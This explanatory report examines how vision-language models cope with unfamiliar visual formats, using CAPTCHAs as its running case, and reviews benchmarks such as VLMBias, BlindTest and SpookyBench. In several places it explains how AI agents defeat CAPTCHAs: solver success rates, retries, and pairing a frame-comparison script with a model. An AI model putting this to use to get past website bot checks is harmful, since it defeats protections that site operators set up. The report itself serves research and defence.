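# How vision-language models handle visual task formats absent from their training

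## What an unseen visual format is, and why CAPTCHAs depend on hard ones

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. After training on very large collections of images and text, VLMs can describe a photograph, read a chart or, with suitable software, operate a web browser. It is less clear how they handle kinds of visual tasks that were not in their training data.

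For more than two decades, websites have used CAPTCHAs ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") to keep automated programs out. These are small puzzles, mostly visual, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. If an unfamiliar puzzle reliably stops a VLM, a website can defend itself by changing puzzles, but this defence is much less useful if the new puzzle works for only a few weeks, or only until someone adjusts the software around the model.

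In this report, a format is a kind of task with its own rule, type of picture and way of answering. An instance is a single puzzle of that kind. For example, the familiar web grid of nine photographs with the instruction to select every picture that contains a bus is a format, and one particular set of nine photographs is an instance of it.

### How a model takes in a picture and acts on it

A VLM cuts a picture into small square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a visual token. It also splits the question into text tokens, each standing for a word or part of a word. It then processes both kinds of token together and produces its answer one text token at a time.

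Anthropic counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels in its Claude models. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives an example with slightly larger patches, in which a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 32 rows of 32 patches. OpenAI bills these 1,024 patches as 1,229 tokens.

Under Anthropic's rule, a 400 by 400 pixel bus grid comes to 225 tokens. With four tiles in each row, each tile is about three and a half patches wide, so the borders between tiles run through the middle of patches. Large pictures can also lose detail before they are cut into patches. Claude's standard tier allows 1,568 tokens per image, and a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot would need 2,691, so it has to shrink to about three quarters of its width and height. A mark only a few pixels across may be lost when that happens.

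An agent is a model that acts in steps. *AI Agents That Matter* notes that the traditional definition covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, even a thermostat, but that the term has narrowed since large language models arrived. In web tasks, software sends the model the task and a screenshot, and the model responds with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The software carries out the action, takes another screenshot, and repeats the process.

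The harness is the software around the model. It controls what the model receives and remembers, and which tools and actions it has. Some harnesses pass on a web page's underlying code as well as its appearance. The example in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* adds a text editor and a command line, which the model can use to write and run small programs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

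An agent can therefore fail a puzzle the model has answered correctly. Its clicks may land in the wrong place, and nothing after that works, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*. It may also run out of time. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, a general VLM, attempt image grids from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, in a live browser. In every failure they observed, the model picked the right tiles, but too late. It needed an average of 38 seconds for one type of grid and 84 for the other, and a session expires after about two minutes.

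Testers usually report Pass@1, the share of instances that a model solves on the first attempt. This can understate the risk to a website, because a visitor who fails normally gets another puzzle. A solver that succeeds on 43.5% of puzzles, the rate of the weaker of two small models that Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested, has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

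### Four degrees of novelty

A tester who calls a puzzle "new" may mean any of several things, which the bus grid helps to keep apart.

The mildest case is a new instance, which keeps the same instruction but uses nine photographs that nobody has used before. Every working CAPTCHA supplies new instances, but they defeat little besides programs that have stored old answers. Buses were the target in 17.2% of the 1,000 grids that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected, so a solver has plenty of practice recognizing them.

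A new object class changes the target, for example from buses to tractors, and how much trouble this causes depends on the solver. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) trained an image classifier that covered 13 object classes and could not have handled a fourteenth. For one type of grid they used a second network that covered only nine of the 13, and their program skipped any puzzle about the remaining four. A VLM has no such list and accepts any word as a target, but it may still fail to find the object. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used a detector that also takes arbitrary keywords, and it solved none of their 24 sixteen-square grids about crosswalks. They attributed this to a crosswalk being a flat pattern on the road.

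A new format may still use pictures of buses, but it changes the rule or the way of answering. For example, the visitor might have to drag the buses into order from nearest to farthest. Training on nine-photograph grids would not teach a model that rule, although general skills learned elsewhere might be enough for the model to follow it.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the format even when the objects stay the same, as two long-established reCAPTCHA grids show. One consists of nine separate photographs. The other is a single photograph cut into sixteen squares, and the solver must select every square that contains part of the object. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 191 of 200 nine-photograph puzzles (95.5%) and 101 of 200 sixteen-square puzzles (50.5%). In the sixteen-square grid, it seldom misidentified the object, and most of its errors involved one to three squares at the object's edge.

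The last degree concerns information in a form that the model does not take in. In a field of random dots, for example, a bus-shaped group might drift to the left while the other dots stay still. A person watching the screen sees a bus, but any single frame shows only dots. OpenAI accepts GIF files as image input only if they are not animated, so a model that receives one such picture receives no motion. A different harness might send a series of frames, or let the model write a program that compares them, and the input would then contain the bus. A failure on such a puzzle is first of all evidence about the input, and it takes a separate test to find out whether the model could have used the same information in another form.

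### Whether a format was really absent from training

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot search it to confirm that a visual format is absent. Even a developer with full access would find the search difficult, because it would have to cover close copies of the puzzle, screenshots, tutorials, forum posts and the code of programs that generate similar items. Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data.

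Such material builds up quickly around a popular format like the image grid. Plesner and colleagues took 11,774 labelled pictures for their solver from a single public dataset. It isn't safe to assume that a model trained on large parts of the web has never seen grids of this sort.

Testers therefore try to make exposure unlikely. They can write new items after a model's training has ended, which is the best evidence available that a format is new to that model. The same items are weaker evidence for later models, which may train on them once they circulate. Testers can also keep a test set private, but then outsiders cannot inspect the items, and the developer still receives them whenever a tester runs a model on the developer's servers.

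Another option is procedural generation, in which a program uses a fixed rule to produce random instances and their answers. The supply is unlimited, and no model can have memorised it. But every instance has the same format, so anyone with the generator, or a fair imitation of it, can produce millions of examples to train a model on that format.

### Novelty, perturbation and a known gap

Novelty is only one way to make a test hard for a machine. A designer can also use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image, computed to make a particular model err while a person sees no difference. In the bus grid, the targeted model would label some of the buses as something else. Plesner and colleagues object that one such scheme has to be tuned to each classifier. This is a weakness because a website does not choose which model its visitors use.

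The remaining way is to pick a task that people are known to do better than programs, even if both are familiar with it. The difference between their success rates is the human–machine gap. Reading distorted text was such a task around 2000. Programs had been reading printed text for years, and people knew the alphabet, but people were far better than programs at reading letters that were bent and crossed out.

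A single puzzle can combine all three, and a low score does not show which of them caused it. They also stop being obstacles for different reasons. A format is no longer novel once examples of it spread, and a perturbation can lose its effect when the attacker switches to another model. A gap in ability closes only when models improve at the task itself, which may take years or, at the current pace, a few months.

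### The 2003 definition

The theory behind CAPTCHAs relies on the gap between what people and computer programs can do. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, describes a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot.

The human part requires that at least a share α of the population succeeds with probability greater than β. The machine part requires that any program that succeeds with probability above η can be used to solve a hard AI problem. An AI problem here consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the right answers. It counts as hard if no current program answers a share δ of the instances correctly within time τ and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find.

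The approach comes from cryptography, where a code's security may rest on the belief that nobody can factor very large numbers in reasonable time. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced factoring with an unsolved problem of machine perception. They then had to prove that beating the test amounts to solving the problem.

One of their constructions, MATCHA, shows how the proof goes. The test displays a picture from a known collection next to a distorted picture, and asks whether the distorted one is a copy of the other. Suppose that someone has a program that does well at this. Given any distorted picture, that person can pair it with every picture in the collection in turn, run the program on each pair, and choose at random among the pictures that the program accepted. The result is a method for recovering originals from distorted copies, which was the hard problem. If the program's success on the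 test is η and the collection holds N pictures, the method finds the right original with a probability of at least

η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pictures, the proof's guarantee is one third for a solver that succeeds 99.9% of the time, but below 5% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. The guarantee is therefore substantial only when the solver is nearly perfect. A program that always answers "copy" passes half the time, so a site would need to repeat the test.

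Von Ahn and colleagues used such proofs to make what they called a win-win argument. Either the CAPTCHA remains unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or someone breaks it, whether a security researcher or even a criminal, and advances AI by solving a useful problem.

The argument has gaps, some of which its authors conceded. The distorted-word test that Yahoo used had no formal proof behind it. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed it about 80% of the time, and they regarded their method as progress in text recognition, but another attacker might have passed it by exploiting a quirk of Yahoo's images, without teaching the field anything. A problem also counts as hard only because researchers agree that it is, and many of them expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. People can also misjudge what is hard for machines. One proposed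 test was based on visual logic puzzles of a type that Mikhail Bongard published, but by 2003 programs solved them more often than people did.

The reply to the worry that programs would eventually solve CAPTCHAs was that a CAPTCHA has to resist them only for the short time a website waits for an answer, whereas an encrypted message may need protection for decades. When a program learns to solve one kind of problem, the site can switch to another without any harm to earlier sessions.

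Two of the conditions in the 2003 paper prevent a CAPTCHA from relying on novelty alone. The designer must publish the code, and the test's security may not depend on a secret database or a secret piece of program. Only the random choices behind each instance stay hidden. A program must also be able to generate the instances with their answers. An attacker can therefore study the format and make as many practice examples as needed. A puzzle that stops programs only because no one has yet prepared a program for it depends on a kind of secrecy that ends the day a website starts using the puzzle, so a CAPTCHA needs some difficulty that remains after that.

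In theory the remaining gap between people and programs can be small, because repeating the test widens it. If the best program passes one round in ten, it will pass two in a row only once in a hundred. But each extra round takes more of the visitor's time. The number of rounds required grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap requires about four times as many rounds, and if programs do as well as people, no number of rounds will separate them.

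### Distorted text, then image grids

Distorted text lasted longest. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes the system that defeated it, which was built to read house numbers in street photographs for use in maps and helped to extract close to 100 million of them. The same method achieved 99.8% accuracy on the hardest text puzzle that reCAPTCHA offered. This is about as close as the record comes to the win-win outcome of 2003, since the method that beat the CAPTCHA was also useful for mapping.

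In December 2014, reCAPTCHA's product manager at Google wrote in *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". So most visitors would now only tick a box while software assessed their behaviour in the background. If the software couldn't determine whether a visitor was human, the visitor would still get a puzzle. A new type of puzzle asked visitors to pick out all pictures that matched a clue, and early examples included cats and turkeys.

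Image grids weakened faster. By 2016 a solver had a success rate of about 71%. In 2024 Plesner and colleagues reported 100%, though their program could make mistakes and skip grids it could not handle, because the service lets a visitor go on to further grids. Both solvers used networks built to recognise objects. In 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions with two free models that run on an ordinary laptop. The models worked zero-shot, meaning without any training on the task or worked examples of it. By then some solvers were also designed to handle many formats.

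### How hard a test can be for people

The 2003 definition also covers what people can do, which was carefully measured only later. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and had each of them solve ten CAPTCHAs of types used on popular websites. They then compared the results with the best figures other researchers had published for automated attacks. The table lists the visual puzzles for which at least part of this comparison was possible. hCaptcha is a rival of reCAPTCHA that also asks for matching images, and Geetest's puzzle asks the visitor to slide a piece into a gap.

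| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | no data | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the figures for programs come from separate papers, which used other samples and in some cases older versions of the puzzles. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues had no direct measure of human accuracy, so they used agreement between participants who received the same image. Average agreement was 65%, or 85% when they ignored capitalization. The participants had also agreed to solve CAPTCHAs for money. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 people left before the end, so the least patient users are probably missing from the main results.

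None of these corrections restores a comfortable lead for people over programs. At face value, people solve 81% of image grids and programs solve 85%. Repeating the test, the remedy of 2003, now favors programs. If a site requires two correct grids in a row, about 66% of people and 72% of programs will pass.

Making each puzzle harder has a similar drawback. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, human accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. The harder setting on reCAPTCHA made no real difference to accuracy. Participants in *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of reCAPTCHA with more than 3,600 users, already found image puzzles annoying.

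Averages also understate the problem, because a website has to admit even its slowest and least able legitimate visitors. Plesner and colleagues describe a good CAPTCHA as the exact boundary between the cleverest machine and the least intelligent person, and add that it should never lock a human out. The 2003 definition represents the people who may fail only as the share 1 − α. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that colour-blind users would struggle with some tests and that people with sensory impairments could not use others at all. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or about three and a half seconds over forty years. The evidence on education conflicts, as *Dazed & Confused* reports an effect on solving time but Searles and colleagues found none.

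A CAPTCHA cannot be harder than its least able legitimate user can manage, and that limit stays roughly the same as models improve. A site that relied on difficulty alone to block a solver with 98% accuracy would shut out many older and visually impaired visitors well before it blocked the solver.

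## Familiar pictures with one detail changed

VLMs can fail at familiar visual tasks. In 2025, the leading models almost always miscounted a dog's legs when the dog had five. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test called VLMBias from such pictures in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Each picture shows a well-known subject with one detail changed, so that the answer a model has learned is wrong. Apart from some patterned grids that Vo and colleagues invented, these are new instances of familiar formats, the mildest degree of novelty.

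The table lists the seven domains with the average results of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The expected answer is the one that would be right for the unaltered subject or, in the grids, the one the surrounding cells suggest.

| Domain | Alteration | Images | Correct answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
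| Car and shoe logos | extra stripes, rings, points or prongs | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | half changed to make the textbook answer false | 396 | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |

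Image generators produced the animals and logos. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each animal from the side and then added a leg, and the researchers kept one clear picture for each of 91 species. They also checked the altered logos by hand and pasted the car logos into place. The researchers used ordinary code to draw the pictures in the other five domains. There are 464 different pictures, each in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

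The questions are neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models named the subject and gave the right count every time. On the altered ones, their mean accuracy was 17.05%. The illusions raise that mean because their questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gets half of them right. Without the illusions, the mean is about 11%. On the altered pictures, the models gave the answer expected from the familiar version 75.7% of the time, which accounts for roughly nine in ten of their errors.

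Repeated attempts helped little. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question. Average accuracy was 17.9% per run, and the models got 26.6% of the questions right at least once. If the attempts had been independent, that second figure would have been about 63%. Offering a new puzzle after each failure, as some websites do, would therefore help a model less here than it does with image grids.

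### How an expectation can outweigh the picture

A VLM answers by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and the picture is only one influence on those probabilities. In a photograph of a five-legged dog, most of the visual tokens cover the head, fur and background, and together they clearly show a dog. Almost every dog in the model's training text and photographs has four legs, so "four" is a very probable answer even without visual evidence from the legs. The evidence for "five" is in the few tokens that cover the extra leg, which is right next to four similar legs.

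Expectations learned in training can outweigh correct visual evidence. Suppose training makes four legs on a dog 10,000 times as likely as five, and the image patches around the legs favor five by 100 to one. Combined, these still favor four by 100 to one, so the model confidently gives the wrong answer. Relying on such expectations is sensible for ordinary photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a shadow or belongs to another dog.

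Several of the experiments fit this sum, although a neural network does not carry it out explicitly. When Vo and colleagues strengthened the expectation by printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, mean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Removing the background weakened the expectation, and accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1% while the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Larger open models, which presumably store more facts about the world, also gave the expected answer more often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 68% for the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 53% for the 7-billion one.

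The expectation does not have to come from training. In the patterned grids, the number of marks in each cell follows a rule that Vo and colleagues made up, and one cell breaks it. Of the wrong answers, 56% were the number that would have fit the rule.

People make the same mistake when they have too little time to look. In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds gave the correct number of legs 50% of the time and the usual number 34% of the time. With two seconds, participants were right 94% of the time.

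### Prompts, examples and tools

Asking the models to be careful improved accuracy only slightly. Telling them to answer only from what is visible raised mean accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. On the animal pictures, telling them to locate each leg before counting added 0.7 points.

Labelled examples helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed both models a normal animal and a five-legged one, each correctly labelled, before asking about a new animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. o4-mini's rose from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right. When the prompt also said the labels were correct and hinted that the new animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% and o4-mini 8.3%. However, the hint reveals much of the answer, because 68 of the 91 animals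 are mammals with an added leg, so always answering "five" would have scored 75%.

In ChatGPT, o4-mini could also run Python code to crop or enlarge parts of a picture. On the largest images, this raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%, partly because it used the tools on just 30% of the questions. When it used them, it averaged 51.6%, but that figure may overstate what the tools contributed because the model chose when to use them. On the animal pictures, it got only 8.3% right even with tools.

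Training models to point, that is, to output the coordinates of each object they find, made more difference. Moondream and Molmo are open models trained this way. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals. The largest Molmo model was right on 90% of the questions where it pointed. The pictures therefore contain enough detail for a small model to count the legs, provided it has to find each one before giving a number.

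### Cannot see, or does not look

A model that answers "four" may be unable to make out the fifth leg, or it may register the leg and answer from memory anyway. Vo and colleagues argue that memory is the main cause, partly because the models scored perfectly on unaltered pictures. But a model that ignored the legs entirely would also answer "four" on those pictures, so the perfect scores show that the models know how many legs a dog has, but not that they counted them. The high share of expected answers doesn't show which explanation is right either, because "four" is also the best guess for a model that cannot make out the legs.

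Vo and colleagues also put the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. This experiment has the same weakness, because a model that couldn't see the extra leg would also answer "yes".

Stronger evidence comes from inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which kept information about an animal's extra leg almost to its final output but did not use it. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The probe was right 95% of the time on the output of the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, and 89% of the time at the last layer of the language model. The complete model scored 49.7%, no better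 than chance, and called 99% of the five-legged animals four-legged.

There are two reasons for caution. The five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, so if the four-legged ones did not, the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing as well as legs. The same model also did badly on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, with the probe right on 99% of them and the complete model on 66%. No well-known fact could mislead the model about these drawings, so a misleading memory is not needed for much of the drop in accuracy between encoder and answer.

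Qwen2.5-VL-7B can get an altered image wrong even when it attends to the altered detail. It answered "4" for an Audi logo altered to have five rings, although its attention weights, which show how strongly each part of the image feeds into an answer, were high on all five.

The logo tests show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. In a pilot, o4-mini correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a white background, so it could evidently detect them. Vo and colleagues then made the task harder by putting the logos on shoes and cars, which added a misleading context but also made the logos smaller. Accuracy was 17.6% on shoes and 0.4% on cars, where the logo takes up even less of the picture. Making the task harder because a model had succeeded was also a mild form of selection against that model.

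Poor perception probably also contributes to the errors on animals. After the hint about an unusual number of legs, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but it was right only 8% of the time. In nearly four out of five cases, it gave some other wrong number. If it had perceived the five legs correctly and erred only because of its expectations, it should have done better with the hint. The design shows that expectations change the answer, but it can't determine how much of any one failure is due to memory and how much to weak vision.

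GPT-5, one of the newest models in the study, scored 30.7% overall. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animal legs only 4.8% of the time.

These pictures would not work as a CAPTCHA as they stand. If every animal had an extra leg, a solver could add one to the usual number. If half the animals were normal, the five models would pass about 51% of single puzzles. Participants who had two seconds to look passed 97%. Requiring five correct answers in a row would then admit about 85% of people and 3% of attempts by those models. But a person had to check each animal picture, and the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA requires a program to generate the puzzles and their answers. Flags and boards drawn by code would meet that requirement, although the pointing models already do much better on flags than the five commercial models.

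### Drawings without a usual answer

Other tests examine perception more directly by using pictures that a model can't answer questions about from memory. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, introduced BlindTest, a set of seven very simple tasks. One shows two bent lines and asks how many times they cross. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) reports that the answer is typically zero, one or two, and describes the drawings as simple enough to rule out help from language or context.

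Four leading models of 2024 averaged 58.07% on BlindTest. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since at least one task is a yes-or-no question about whether two circles overlap. The models had the most trouble when shapes touched or were close together. Linear probes showed that here, too, the vision encoders captured enough information to solve the tasks. BlindTest is therefore early evidence that models lose visual detail between the encoder and the answer, even when memory does not interfere.

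*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 388 questions of 22 types based on tests of visual development and textbooks for children under 12. In one question, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three colored bins, and the model has to say which bin each item goes in. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at the crossings and swapped two of the bins.

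When BabyVision appeared in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model, scoring 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On a subset of 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind six-year-olds, though all the children came from one school. Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, was among the hardest tasks for the models. The best model scored 20.5% on it, and the adults scored 100%.

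Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They propose that a model converts the picture into something close to language before it reasons, and so loses properties that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. The transcripts are consistent with this, since the model describes a line's route in words where a person would follow it with a finger. But a model's written explanation is not a reliable record of what happens inside it, so this remains a hypothesis.

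Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on 1,400 similar questions would help a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but on tasks that involve following lines it fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the format was not the main obstacle, although a larger model or more training might have given a different result.

ZeroBench, from 2025, also includes photographs, and its questions require several steps of careful looking. One of the 100 questions shows a menu at an angle and asks for the total price of one of everything. The ZeroBench project page reports that all 20 models tested at release scored 0% on the first attempt. They were bound to do badly because the designers used adversarial filtering, which means selecting questions that models fail. The 0% is therefore a baseline, not a measure of how poorly models see. With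 five attempts per question, the best model solved 7%. *ZeroBench* reports that a year later, the best result with five attempts was 19%, and the best model solved 6% of the questions on all five tries.

### Better vision or better tools

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published newer scores in July 2026 with its model *Kimi K3*. They cover the two harder tests but not BlindTest. For ZeroBench, the table shows the percentage of questions a model solved at least once in five attempts.

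| Model | ZeroBench, no tools | ZeroBench, with Python | BabyVision, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 46 | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 41 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 41 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 35 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 34 | 81.2 |

In about half a year, the best score on BabyVision rose from 49.7% to 90.5%, which is close to the adult average. Much of the rise may come from code, since Moonshot reports BabyVision scores only with Python, and Chen and colleagues mention no such tool in their original test. A program can enlarge a corner of the picture, or follow a colored line pixel by pixel without switching to another line at a crossing. Later models may also have trained on the questions and answers, which Chen and colleagues published.

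ZeroBench allows a cleaner comparison, because Moonshot ran the same models with and without Python. Between early 2025 and July 2026, the best score without tools rose from 7% to 23%. Using Python doubled that to 46%. Models got better at answering directly from the picture, but more than half of the total gain depended on running code. Part of the improvement without tools may also come from how the designers filtered the questions, since newer models may not share the particular weaknesses of the models used for filtering.

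Direct perception remains uneven. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual abilities, none of the five models reached 60%.

Tools might not help as much with altered pictures, because a model may not use them. In the VLMBias experiment, o4-mini ran code on 47% of the questions about patterned grids but only 11% of those about logos. The need to check a count is more obvious with a grid full of small marks than with an ordinary-looking shoe.

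## Shapes visible only in motion, and pictures that mislead

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 short videos. Each frame looks like the static on an old television, so unlike the fifth leg in the VLMBias pictures, the answer can't be found by looking carefully at a single picture. A word or an object appears only while the video plays, because its dots move differently from the dots around it.

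### SpookyBench

The 451 videos last seven seconds on average. Words appear in 210 of them, silhouettes of objects in 184, and moving scenes, such as a man playing basketball, in 57. In the word and object videos, the dots inside the shape drift one way and those outside drift the other. To make the moving scenes, Upadhyay and colleagues estimated the depth of each part of an ordinary video. They then made the dots over the nearer parts move and kept the rest still.

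Six people watched every video and typed what they saw. They were right 98.0% of the time overall and 94.3% on the moving scenes, the hardest category. All 29 models scored 0%, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts stated that the content was visible only through changes over time, and a longer version included step-by-step instructions on what to look for. Upadhyay and colleagues also checked for nearly correct answers and found none. Some replies consisted of timestamps or repeated part of the question, and the Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed.

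These scores are hard to reconcile with one analysis in the paper, in which accuracy on words jumps from about 0% to 85.7% once the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Both results can be right only if that analysis used clearer videos than the benchmark does.

A higher frame rate helped people but not models. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different rates. They identified 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and none at 1, so a model that receives one frame per second gets a video that people can't read either. But the four models in the same experiment scored 0% at every rate.

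Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a task, did not help either. Two open models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, still scored 0% on the test videos after up to 30 passes through 400 SpookyBench training videos. The supplement to the conference version, *Time Blindness* (2026), reports the same result for 100 and for 1,100 training videos.

### Two frames of random dots

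A single row of twelve dots can show how the videos work. In frame 1, a coin toss decides whether each dot is white (1) or black (0). Dots 5 to 9 belong to the figure and the others to the background. In frame 2, the figure's pattern moves one place to the right and the background's moves one place to the left. The figure itself stays at positions 5 to 9, like a window with a pattern sliding behind it. New coin tosses fill the gaps at positions 4, 5 and 12.

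| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apparent motion | ← | ← | ← | ← | ← | → | → | either | → | ← | ← | none |

Frame 1 contains no information about the figure. Its twelve dots are independent coin tosses, so each of the 4,096 possible rows is equally likely wherever the figure is. The same is true of frame 2, because each of its dots is either a copy of a different dot from frame 1 or a new toss. No program could find the figure from either frame alone except by luck.

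The last row of the table comes from comparing the two frames. A dot in frame 2 may have moved right if it has the same value as its left-hand neighbor in frame 1, or left if it has the same value as its right-hand neighbor. The dots at positions 6, 7 and 9 can only have moved right, and position 8 fits either direction, so the comparison places the figure at positions 6 to 9. It misses position 5, where a new dot happens to match the background's motion.

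Single dots can mislead in this way because two unrelated dots match half the time. A patch of ten dots will match in the wrong direction only about once in 1,024 cases, so a program that compares small patches makes few mistakes away from the edges. Repeating the comparison on every row of a picture traces the outline of a letter or an animal.

### How a model loses the signal

This method needs the exact position of each dot in both frames. A typical VLM samples a limited number of frames from a video, and its vision encoder turns each one into tokens separately. Encoders learn to keep what is useful for describing ordinary pictures, such as edges, textures and objects. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels can hold 784 dots, but a token that records little more than "fine black and white speckle" will be much the same for figure and background. The language model receives the tokens from all the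 frames and could in principle compare them, but the positions of the dots are probably lost by then.

The evidence for this account is incomplete. With the five-legged animals, a simple classifier could still find the extra leg in the encoder's output. Upadhyay and colleagues ran a related test by training two vision networks, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, to detect whether a video contained any shape. Both were about 53% accurate, while guessing would give 50%. But V-JEPA 2 is built for video and processes frames together, so encoding frames separately cannot explain its failure.

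Image size may explain it. The two networks received frames of 256 by 256 pixels, while the original videos measure 960 by 540. If the researchers shrank the frames to fit, each new pixel averaged about eight old ones, and dots one to three pixels wide would mostly have blurred into grey. The researchers also report 0% for a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, that they trained on the same yes-or-no question. A model that couldn't see the videos should still get about half of the answers right, so the score suggests a fault in the training or in the answer format.

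Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that current architectures cannot process information conveyed only through motion. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that these particular models did not learn to do so from about a thousand examples.

### A blind input channel or a hard problem

The main objection to SpookyBench as a test of machines is that ordinary software can recover most of the shapes, as Upadhyay and colleagues themselves show. They used a 2003 method to estimate how each part of a picture moves between two frames, drew the resulting edges onto the noisy frames, and gave these to the same models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 0% to 51.5%. GPT-4o identified 83.3% of the objects but only 3.5% of the moving scenes, where arms, legs and other parts move separately and break up the outline.

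A model can fail on a visual format because the necessary information is lost before the model can reason about it, or because no known program can solve the task even with all the information. SpookyBench's words and objects mainly cause the first kind of failure. Changing the harness, without changing the model, is enough to overcome much of it.

This difference matters more to a website than the 0% score, because an attacker can combine programs. A short script can compare the frames and pass the outline to a VLM, which only has to read a word. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a similar case, a puzzle in which the visitor turns the round center of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences solved ten out of ten in 0.006 seconds with a script based on circle detection from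 the 1970s. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, while GPT-4o got one.

The attacker does have to choose the right software. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study by Tangemann and colleagues in which 40 neural networks for estimating motion failed to separate random-dot figures from their background, while a model of motion-sensitive brain cells did as well as people. Researchers are still writing programs for this kind of task, such as *GenMatter* (2026), which groups moving dots into objects.

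### Newer models and ordinary video

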